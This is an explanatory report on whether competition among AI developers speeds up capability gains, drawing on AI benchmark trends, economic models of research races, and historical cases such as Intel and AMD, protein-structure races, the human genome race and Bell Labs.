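# Competitive Pressure and the Speed of AI Capability Gains

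## What does it mean to say that competition speeds up AI?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete to build the most capable systems, and each expects its rivals to get ahead if it slows down. Many people conclude that this rivalry makes AI improve faster than it otherwise would. The conclusion matters to anyone who wants to know how soon AI systems will surpass human experts, or whether a company or a government could slow the work down. Testing it takes care, because "faster" can mean several things and because nobody can observe how AI would have improved without the rivalry.

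### Who competes, and for what

Few companies work at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. Between March 2023 and June 2026, every model that set a new record on the research group Epoch AI's scale of general capability, which covers released models, came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Other American developers, such as Meta and xAI, and Chinese ones, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, score lower. Several of the Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whereas the three leaders mostly sell access to models that stay on their own computers. Governments also have a stake, especially those of the United States and China, which regard a lead in AI as a source of economic and military strength.

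AI companies compete for customers and for the money to build the next model. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated in spring 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Both companies also aim to automate AI research itself, and the first to succeed might improve its systems too quickly for the others to keep up.

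### What goes into a better model

Progress in AI has four main inputs: chips, data, algorithms (the methods of training and running a model), and researchers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company's total spending on chips and data centres is far higher. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023. If competition speeds up progress at the frontier, it must do so by attracting more of these inputs or by changing how developers use them.

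A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the material badly. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a reward strengthens whatever led to a good attempt. For mathematics and programming, the reward can be verifiable, meaning that it comes from an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes a test. This lets developers run very large numbers of attempts without a human marking each one.

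Until recently, most gains came from larger pre-training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that gains now come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Models that first write out intermediate steps are called reasoning models. OpenAI introduced the first one in September 2024.

### Measuring the speed

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. Epoch AI notes that the best models tend to reach the top of a benchmark's scale within one to three years, after which the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with scores for 264 models.

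Not every model has taken every test, so the method has to estimate model ability and test difficulty together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index built from mathematics tests. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where θᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, *a*ⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

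On its main index, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. The index is more reliable for measuring a trend over years than for assessing a single release. Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate.

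The index also depends on which tests exist. Many of them cover programming and mathematics, where verifiable rewards make training easiest, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a specialised model can score low even if it is highly skilled in its own field. A high score also does not guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models, including the top two on the index, real tasks from its own office, and none of the models met the standard it sets for employees.

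METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more concrete measure, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the human time to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

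By early 2026 this measure also showed faster progress. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that horizons had once doubled about every seven months and now doubled every three and a half, which raises yearly growth from about threefold to about tenfold. Some commenters were doubtful because the stricter 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its older pace. The 50% and 80% horizons can differ greatly for the same model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data in October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%.

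METR has been running out of hard tasks, which makes its estimates for recent models less reliable. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 hours to about 60, and a METR staff member quoted by Understanding AI called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR (2026) reports that a correction to its curve-fitting in March 2026 cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR now treats any reading above 16 hours as unreliable, and when Metavert checked in October, it had logged no new measurements since 8 May. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when their work is judged more holistically.

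### The example of ARC-AGI-3

AI scores on one benchmark rose from almost zero to full marks within 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, presents a collection of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and at least two of them solved it completely.

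Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and controls what it can remember between moves. At launch the foundation used the same basic harness for every model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When its reasoning was kept and long records were summarised, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all developers and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features.

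| 2026 | Model | Common or Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November score of 100% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the 70.3% is from ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Much of the press compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later corrected the comparison. Compared like for like, the score rose from 0.5% in March to 70.3% in November, which is still very fast.

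The scoring rule makes the rise look steeper than the underlying improvement. For each level a model completes, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model gets 1% if it takes ten times as many actions as the human, 25% if it takes twice as many, and nothing if it doesn't finish the level. A model can therefore improve a lot while its score stays near zero. In July 2026, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol was within two points of the record on Epoch's capability index but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

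### Frontier, releases and followers

Figures like these can mix up three kinds of speed. The speed of the frontier is how fast the best existing system improves. The speed of releases is how often companies release new models to customers. The speed of followers is how quickly everyone else reaches a level the leader has already passed. Competition could increase any one of these without changing the other two.

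Companies can release models more often without making much progress. GPT-5 Pro came out two months after GPT-5 and raised the record on Epoch AI's index by 0.3 points, or about a week's progress at the usual rate. A company can also use a model internally for months before selling access, so releasing it sooner makes a capability public earlier without speeding up its development. Because more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress, Epoch's study of acceleration recalculated the trends using daily values along a line drawn between successive record holders. Its conclusions held.

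Followers can catch up faster through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Bengio and colleagues conclude that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy, though it spreads advanced capabilities quickly. The best open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by some months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 on Epoch's index in July 2026, a level that OpenAI had passed by March.

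A leading company catching up with its rivals can also be mistaken for acceleration. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On the company's own version of the index, the model represented six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates for Epoch's version, which compares all developers, placed it on the existing trend. Todd thought it quite possible that Anthropic had been behind and had now caught up, which would explain a sudden gain for the company with little change at the frontier.

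### The missing comparison

Epoch measured the frontier gaining 14 index points a year. If it would gain only 10 without pressure from rivals, then competition makes progress 1.4 times as fast. The 10 is invented for this example, and the real figure can't be measured because a world without that pressure does not exist.

A world with less competition could take more than one form. In one, fewer companies work on AI. They might attract less money between them, which could slow the frontier, or they might pool researchers who now duplicate one another's experiments, which could speed it up. In another, all the present companies exist but a common rule limits how fast any of them may develop AI. Such a rule is a form of pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability development. It removes the reward for racing, which means developing faster than a company would if it did not expect rivals to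 get ahead. Anyone who says that competition speeds up AI should specify which of these worlds they have in mind, since the size of the effect may differ a great deal between them.

Comparing periods in the real world also does not settle whether competition speeds up AI. Epoch found that progress accelerated on three of its four measures of capability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The acceleration coincided with new training methods and greater use of computing power when models answer, which could explain all of it. Competition may have led companies to adopt these methods sooner, but the trend would look the same if it had not. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with tight limits on attempts and tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. Comparing companies helps little more, because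 no group of them is unaffected by competition. They read the same research, draw on the same pool of researchers and chip makers, and can see what the others are doing.

### Rival companies and rival copies

"Competition" has a second meaning in AI. In self-play, a system improves by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. Self-play is one kind of bootstrapped training, in which a model learns from problems, answers or judgements that it or an earlier version produced. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple case. A model writes new puzzles, solves them, passes the solutions through an automatic checker and trains on the reasoning that worked, then repeats this, possibly over millions of puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this, deliberate or not, raised scores on its two earlier benchmarks. Its published evidence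 is that a Google model used the benchmark's colour code without being given it. This is good evidence that the model's training data included such puzzles, but weaker evidence that the model produced them itself.

A company with no rivals could train its models in this way. If these methods account for much of the recent pace, then some of the speed that people credit to the market comes from chips and automatic checks, and would continue with fewer competitors. The two kinds of competition can also reinforce each other. A developer that fears a rival has more reason to adopt whatever method learns fastest, and a method that needs little human data lets a developer with enough chips turn money into capability more quickly. The same is true of using AI in AI research. According to Globaia, METR judged in November 2026 that this was speeding up progress at Anthropic.

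## Why would a rival make a developer work faster?

Long before AI companies existed, economists were asking whether rivalry speeds up research. They usually start from a firm's incentive to innovate, which Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines as the profit it can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it did not. A rival can lower the profit from investing, which discourages research, but it can also lower the profit from not investing, which encourages it. Much of the disagreement in this literature is about which falls more.

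### What a monopolist stands to lose

Suppose a company with no competitors earns $10 billion a year, and an invention would raise this to $15 billion. The invention is worth only $5 billion a year to the company, because the new profit replaces the old one. A newcomer with no existing business would gain the full $15 billion. Arrow (1962) made this argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, and economists now call the reduced incentive to invent that comes from existing profits the replacement effect.

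The newcomer gains the full amount only if the invention cuts costs so far that the old technology can't compete. After a smaller improvement, the newcomer has to keep its price below the cost of the old technology, so it earns less, but Arrow showed that it still gains more than the monopolist would. A monopolist keeps its price high and sells fewer units, so a saving on each unit is worth less to it. For a very small improvement, the ratio of the newcomer's gain to the monopolist's equals the ratio of competitive output to monopoly output, which is two to one if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

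Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything for its market. He considered a market closer to competition if newcomers could challenge a temporary monopoly with their own inventions. By that standard, today's leading AI developers are competitive firms, so his argument applies mostly to a hypothetical world with a single protected developer. It also applies in part to a company with an older business at risk. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, so it had more to lose from a good chatbot than OpenAI did.

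The argument also concerns cheaper ways of making an existing product, whereas AI developers compete mainly by releasing new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to develop a new product. One reason, according to Gilbert, is that a monopolist can sell the old and new versions side by side and charge different customers different prices. If the new product makes the old one obsolete, this advantage disappears and the newcomer again has more to gain. AI falls in between, since a new frontier model replaces the last one for difficult work while developers keep selling cheaper, weaker models.

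The ranking can also reverse when a newcomer threatens the monopolist. Gilbert describes a 1982 model, written with David Newbery, in which two firms bid for a patent and the higher spender is certain to win. Suppose the monopolist earns 10, but each firm would earn 4 if the newcomer got the patent. The newcomer would spend up to 4 to win it, while the monopolist would spend up to 6 to stop its profit falling from 10 to 4. Jennifer Reinganum later showed that the incumbent instead spends less than its challenger when success is partly luck and the invention makes the old technology obsolete. This is because the incumbent may keep its old profits for some time even if it does nothing. Both cases occur in AI. Larger training runs have improved models fairly predictably, so a rich incumbent can buy that kind of progress, but a new method such as the reasoning model is harder to buy.

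The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw monopoly more favourably. He thought firms do research because they hope for a period of monopoly profit, and that large firms are better able to pay for that research. If rivals can copy an invention at once, competition drives the price down to the cost of production and the inventor never recovers what it spent. Gilbert finds that theory supports both sides. Competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the inventor has exclusive rights, and generally weakens it when the inventor does not, though there are important exceptions.

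No patent stops a rival from building a similar AI model, and distillation helps followers catch up, so a developer has only months to recoup the cost of a lead. An economic model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz fits this situation better than Arrow's does. In it, adding firms raises the industry's total spending on research, but each firm improves its technology less, and the firms duplicate one another's work. So when competition brings more money into AI, that doesn't prove progress is faster.

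### A race for a single prize

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, asked what happens when more firms pursue the same invention. The first to succeed wins a prize worth *V*, and the others get nothing. A firm that spends *x* has a hazard rate *h*(*x*), which is its chance of succeeding per unit of time if it has not succeeded yet. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.2 a year would wait five years on average if it worked alone. Its rivals together succeed at rate *a*, and the firm discounts future income at rate *r*.

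The firm's chance of winning, discounted for the delay, is *h*/(*r* + *a* + *h*). Loury's firms pay the whole cost at the start, so each expects a payoff of

*hV*/(*r* + *a* + *h*) − *x*.

One more dollar of spending raises the first term by *h*′*V*(*r* + *a*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*)², where *h*′ is the extra hazard rate that the dollar buys. The firm keeps spending until this gain falls to one dollar. Faster rivals reduce the gain whenever the firm's own hazard rate, *h*, is below its rivals' combined rate, *a*, plus the discount rate, *r*. This is always true with two or more identical firms, so each additional rival makes every firm spend less.

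Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reply to Loury whose subtitle is *A Reformulation*, changed how the firms pay. Each firm now spends *x* per year until somebody wins. Leaving aside any fixed cost of entry, its expected payoff is

*W* = (*hV* − *x*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*),

and its best level of spending satisfies *h*′(*V* − *W*) = 1. Here *W* is the value of still being in an unfinished race. A firm that wins gives up *W* and receives *V*, so it gains the difference. An extra rival lowers *W* and leaves *V* unchanged, which makes winning now more attractive, and each firm spends more.

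The two models reach different results because they assume that firms pay for research at different times. A rival's early success shortens the time in which a firm's research can earn a return. A firm that paid in advance has lost its money by then, but one that pays as it goes stops spending when the rival succeeds, so a crowded race does less to discourage it from investing.

Both results assume identical firms and diminishing returns to extra spending. Lee and Wilde's also requires that *W* be positive, meaning the race is worth running. Whichever way firms pay, adding firms brings the first success sooner, as long as a change in one firm's effort causes only smaller changes in the others'. Otherwise, the existing firms could cut back enough to cancel out the newcomer's work, or keep raising their effort without limit.

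An invented case shows the size of the effects. Let the prize be $100 billion and the discount rate 10% a year, and let *h*(*x*) = 0.1√*x*, with *x* in billions of dollars. A firm then has to quadruple its spending to double its hazard rate. Solving the two models for identical firms gives:

| Number of firms | Paid at the start: spending per firm | Expected wait for first success | Paid until someone wins: spending per firm per year | Expected wait for first success |
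|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.3 billion | 3.3 years | $5.4 billion | 4.3 years |
| 2 | $12.3 billion | 1.4 years | $12.9 billion | 1.4 years |
| 3 | $10.5 billion | 1.0 years | $16.7 billion | 0.8 years |
| 4 | $8.9 billion | 0.8 years | $18.7 billion | 0.6 years |

When firms pay at the start, the first rival makes the lone firm spend more, because a new rival reduces spending only if *h* is smaller than *r* + *a*, and a firm without rivals does not meet that condition. Each further rival makes every firm spend less, but the wait still shortens because more firms are trying. Applied to AI, this means progress is faster with four firms than with two, even though no firm works harder.

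Some of the speed-up also comes from having a second laboratory rather than from rivalry. In the models, each firm has one laboratory, and two laboratories are faster than one whoever owns them. If firms pay as they go and a single owner runs both laboratories, it spends $3.2 billion a year on each and expects to wait 2.8 years. Two rivals spend $12.9 billion a year each and expect to wait 1.4 years. They spend more because part of what each gains by succeeding first is the other's loss, which economists call business stealing. Loury concluded that this makes each firm spend more than is best for society, leaving aside any benefits to society beyond the prize. Lee and Wilde reached the same conclusion with their version of the costs.

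A single owner may find it hard to pursue two approaches at once. Gilbert gives the example of Intel, which tried to develop two kinds of microprocessor design and eventually dropped one. Independent firms may also have different hunches about what will work. In the models, each firm's success is independent of the others', but AI developers read the same papers and often try the same ideas. When they do, a second developer raises the chance that at least one succeeds by less than it would in the models.

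AI developers pay for research both upfront and as they go. Salaries and rented computing time are continuing costs, which a company could cut if a rival won, as in Lee and Wilde's model. A data centre is closer to the upfront cost in Loury's model, though its owner can use it for the next AI model or rent it out. Overall, continuing costs seem to describe AI research better, which favours the view that rivals make each developer work harder.

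The single prize fits AI less well. Several developers sell similar systems at the same time, and the lead can change within months. A single prize is more plausible for the automation of AI research, if the first developer to achieve it would then be too far ahead to catch. The models also assume that a firm can lose only what it spends. A developer that expects to be ruined by a rival's success, or believes that the rival would use it dangerously, has more reason to hurry than either formula implies. Some models of the AI race also assume that haste raises the risk of a disaster that harms everyone.

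Doraszelski (2003) points to another assumption about these races, that a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now and not on what it learned earlier. Under this assumption, no firm can be ahead. It describes AI poorly, because developers build on their earlier models, data, software and experience.

### Leaders and laggards

Once knowledge accumulates, a firm can adjust its effort to how far ahead or behind it is. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms whose chance of success rises with experience. The market is too small for both, so each expects to lose money if they race to the end. The firm with a head start, even a tiny one, will be first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. Its competitor would then have to quit, and since both firms can foresee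 this, the competitor quits at once and leaves the leader with no competition.

The race continues if the firm behind can jump ahead. This can happen when research has several stages and luck decides who completes the first stage, or when firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In the version with a delay, a firm chooses in each period to advance one step, advance two steps at more than twice the cost, or stop. Suppose the prize is 20, a single step costs 1, a double step costs 3, and both firms are four steps from the end. Each takes double steps, and they finish together in two periods. If the second firm is two steps further back, it drops out, because even a double step would leave it behind and a firm in that position expects to earn nothing. The leader then takes single steps and needs four periods, as a monopolist would. If the gap is one step, each firm chooses at random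 so that its rival can't predict its move. The leader takes either a single or a double step, and the follower either takes a double step or quits.

In this model, a larger prize makes firms compete harder when they are level or one step apart, but has no effect once the gap is two steps or more. If investors put more money into AI because they expected a larger eventual reward, it would therefore do little to revive a race that one developer had clearly won. Followers also give up at smaller gaps as the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks towards zero. AI developers often keep a new AI system to themselves for months, so rivals cannot be sure how far behind they are. By this reasoning, secrecy helps to keep those rivals in the race.

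The laggards in AI, such as Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers, have mostly stayed in the race. The market has room for several sellers, some firms have backers with aims other than profit, and a new method can let a follower jump ahead. These conditions differ from the assumptions under which a follower gives up.

Most of the related models agree that competitors move faster when the race is close. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), however, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added uncertainty about the research itself and found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reached much the same result for a race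 with two stages. There is also some experimental support. In the laboratory patent races of *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), average effort was highest when the players were tied.

It is less clear who works harder when one firm is far ahead. Doraszelski let a firm's chance of success depend on both its current spending and its accumulated knowledge, and solved the model by computer. Gilbert reports that a leader in this model can spend less because of what it already knows, while the follower spends more to catch up. If each addition to knowledge helps less than the last, the follower always outspends the leader. Competition is also not necessarily most intense when firms are level. A leading AI developer may therefore ease off, depending on how research translates into success, but theory alone can't settle whether it will. Reinganum (1983), in *Practical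 Implications of Game Theoretic Models of R and D*, had already observed that individual models give clear answers but together leave considerable controversy, and called for empirical tests.

### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues combined the two tendencies in one model and compared it with data. When two firms are level, they already compete away much of their profit. Stronger competition leaves them even less, so each has more to gain by pulling ahead. A laggard that catches up earns only the profit of a level firm, and because stronger competition reduces that profit, it discourages the laggard from trying.

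As competition grows, innovation first rises and then falls, forming an inverted U. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to pull ahead, so many industries stay evenly matched, and a little more competition makes them innovate faster. As competition becomes intense, firms do pull ahead, more industries have a leader and a laggard, and the discouraging effect on laggards begins to outweigh the incentive to pull ahead.

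An earlier version of the paper, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2002), describes the data as patents that British firms filed in the United States. Aghion and colleagues found strong evidence of the inverted U. They also found support for two further predictions, that the gap between leaders and followers widens with competition and that the curve is steeper in industries where firms are more evenly matched. These predictions matter because other explanations could also produce the curve. Gilbert describes one such explanation, a model by Klaus Schmidt in which managers innovate to avoid bankruptcy. Moderate competition pushes them to work harder, but intense competition takes away so many sales that innovating no longer pays.

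The idea shaped much of the later research, which Griffith and Van Reenen review in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. Gilbert stresses that innovation also changes the amount of competition, which is a problem for these studies. A firm that invents something valuable may drive out its rivals, so a market can have few firms because innovation was fast. Patents are also an imperfect measure of progress, particularly in AI, where a developer can make a large advance and keep it secret.

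If the mechanism applies to AI, it should push the leading developers to go faster, because they are too close together for any of them to rely on its lead. It would discourage developers further back and slow their attempts to catch up. That would slow progress at the frontier only if the leaders then felt safe enough to relax, or if one of the discouraged developers would otherwise have overtaken them.

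In all of these models except Schmidt's, firms seek profit, but some AI developers want to build very capable systems for other reasons. Gilbert notes that, as Philippe Aghion and colleagues suggested in 1999, managers may adopt new technology because they enjoy it. Competition could then slow innovation, because the threat of bankruptcy would force such managers to spend less on new technology. An AI company whose founders would pursue the most capable system anyway might respond to a price war by cutting its research budget, though so far investors have been willing to cover very large losses.

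## Did competition speed up earlier technologies?

Economists have tried to measure how rivalry affects the pace of research in a few industries and one field of science. Some simulated an industry with a firm removed. Others compared researchers who had reason to race with those who did not, or followed a market after a legal settlement opened it to competition.

### Intel without AMD

Between 1993 and 2004, Intel and AMD made about 95% of the processors in personal computers, and processor speed doubled roughly every seven quarters. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimate that processors would have improved 4.2% faster if AMD had never existed. Each doubling would have taken about four weeks less.

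In Goettler and Gordon's model, each firm sets a price and a research budget every quarter, and each research success raises the quality of its best chip by one step. A firm that is behind improves more easily because it can learn from the leader. Buyers decide whether to replace the chip they own or wait for a better or cheaper one. Goettler and Gordon chose the model's settings so that the simulated industry matched the real one on measures such as average prices and rates of improvement. Then they removed AMD and ran the simulation again.

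The result depends on processors not wearing out. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so Intel was competing with its own past sales and had to keep improving its chips whether or not AMD existed. Without AMD, it could also have charged about 50% more, which would have made each upgrade more profitable and research more worthwhile. Buyers would still have been about $12 billion a year worse off.

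The simulated monopolist spends twice as much on research as Intel and AMD combined, but its chips improve only 4.2% faster. Tougher competition slows progress further. When Intel competes with an identical copy of itself instead of AMD, the best chip improves 16% more slowly, because the two firms cut prices so far that research is less profitable.

Other conditions reverse the result. If first-time buyers arrived fast enough, a monopolist would innovate less than two rivals, because upgrades would matter less to its sales. The same would happen if buyers cared a lot about quality and little about price, though the estimates for processors are far from that point. If firms set prices without considering future upgrades, two firms improve their chips about 2% faster than one. The effect is small and its direction depends on the assumptions, so the study is stronger evidence that AMD made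 little difference to the pace of innovation than that a monopoly innovates faster.

### Newcomers in disk drives

Intel and AMD were both established firms, but Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used a similar kind of model to compare established firms with newcomers among makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. The established firms had lower costs and strong reasons to move before their rivals, yet they introduced new products later than the newcomers. Igami's 2013 draft attributes at least 51% of the delay to the fear of losing sales of existing products, which is Arrow's replacement effect.

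This supports Arrow's view that newcomers have more to gain from an invention. But the 51% is a share of the gap between two groups of firms. It doesn't measure how much newcomers sped up the arrival of better drives across the industry.

The number of major disk drive makers later fell from about a dozen to three as firms merged. Igami and Uetake (2016) studied these mergers and found that innovation increased with the number of competitors up to a point, after which additional competitors made little difference. They concluded that regulators should block mergers once five or fewer firms remain, but they based this advice on prices and on what firms lose if they cannot sell themselves to a rival, as well as on innovation.

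### Racing to publish a protein structure

Biologists commonly find a protein's three-dimensional shape by growing crystals of it, collecting X-ray data from them and fitting a model to the data. They deposit the resulting structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores its quality. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses 20,434 of these structures to measure how long the work took and how good it was.

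Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before the work began. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Teams finished these structures two and a half months sooner, but the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

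Hill and Stein checked whether promising proteins might be harder to work on by looking at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups had less reason to race, and they spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while other teams spent less time on them. If the difference is due to competition, competition shortened the work on promising proteins by more than four months, or about 20%, and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

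A survey experiment found a similar effect. Structural biologists who imagined that a rival was almost certainly working on the same problem expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined they were probably alone. They also planned slightly fewer checks. Researchers in other fields said they would hurry too. But only about a tenth of the structural biologists who received the survey completed it, and people don't always do what they say they would.

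The archive's timings also leave out the time it takes to grow the crystals, because they start when a team collects its X-ray data. At every level of promise, the structural genomics groups deposited their structures sooner than other teams, by more than a year on average. Their proteins were somewhat simpler, but part of the reason is that other scientists usually wait until they have a draft paper before depositing anything. Competition for credit therefore sped up the most promising projects, but the same concern with publication delayed deposits.

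Later teams made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, usually by repeating the experiment from scratch. At $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. With other assumptions about the price of a structure, the range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The range is wide partly because it is hard to tell which repeated structures were repairs.

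Whether the race helped depends on what the structure is for. A biologist who only wants to understand what a protein does can often use a rough structure, and the race makes one available months earlier. Drug designers need a more accurate one, but about 35% of the structures by competing teams fell short of a proposed resolution standard. Improved versions took 3.1 years on average to appear, so a race that saved four months could delay a usable structure by years.

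### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort that began in 1990, originally planned to finish reading the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 a private venture led by the biologist Craig Venter, soon to be called Celera, announced that it would produce a version by 2001, four years earlier. The public project then twice moved its own target dates earlier.

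| | Working draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Target before September 1998 | – | 2005 |
| Target in autumn 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| Target in March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| Achieved | June 2000 | Spring 2003 |

The timing suggests that Celera caused the Human Genome Project to move up its deadlines. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* described the first change as a response to Venter and noted that the new date for a draft was roughly the same as Celera's. When the dates moved again, Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* reported that some researchers partly credited the race.

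The project's leaders gave other reasons for both changes. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute (1998), the first new plan came out of a year and a half of consultation, so work on it began before Venter's announcement. In *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, which set out the plan, Collins, Patrinos and colleagues (1998) credited better technology and experience with large-scale sequencing, and mentioned the private ventures as possible partners. For the second change, the institute's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* pointed to three years of trials, which had cut the cost to 20 to 30 cents per letter. The 1998 plan's goal for 2003 was 25 cents or less.

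Both explanations may be right, for different parts of the work. The draft is easier to credit to rivalry, because its first target date matched Celera's. But the draft was also easier to produce, since it could have gaps and more errors. Collins and colleagues noted that by October 1998, partly finished sequence was already reaching public databases about twice as fast as finished sequence. Promising a draft therefore made an earlier major announcement possible partly by lowering the standard.

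The Human Genome Project finished its sequence about two years ahead of its original schedule, but falling costs could explain that even without competition from Celera. Competition may have helped by attracting money. In March 1999 the project's American and British funders announced about $160 million in new funding for sequencing, but nobody knows how much they would have given without Celera.

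The two sides also did not work separately, since the public laboratories released their data within 24 hours and Celera could use it. The Washington Times (2000) reported that Celera kept its own data back until its map was complete. At the same time, the five largest public laboratories began to meet weekly and share materials and methods. If the public project did speed up because of Celera, closer cooperation among the public laboratories may have been part of the reason.

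### Opening up Bell's technology

People who think research moves faster when it is concentrated in a single organisation can cite Bell Labs. It was the research arm of the Bell System, which held a near-monopoly of American telephone service, and its scientists invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser. In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge. More than half of them were used mainly outside telecommunications. The case shows what happens when others gain access to a dominant firm's technology but the firm is not split up.

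In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, as a sign that these companies were building on Bell's inventions. The settlement raised these citations by 17% over the first five years. The rise was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies. Bell built less on its own patents, but the increase among others outweighed this. In the version published in 2020, which compares Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners, the increase lasted.

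None of the increase came in telecommunications. Bell's telephone companies kept buying equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so rivals had few customers even though they could now use the technology.

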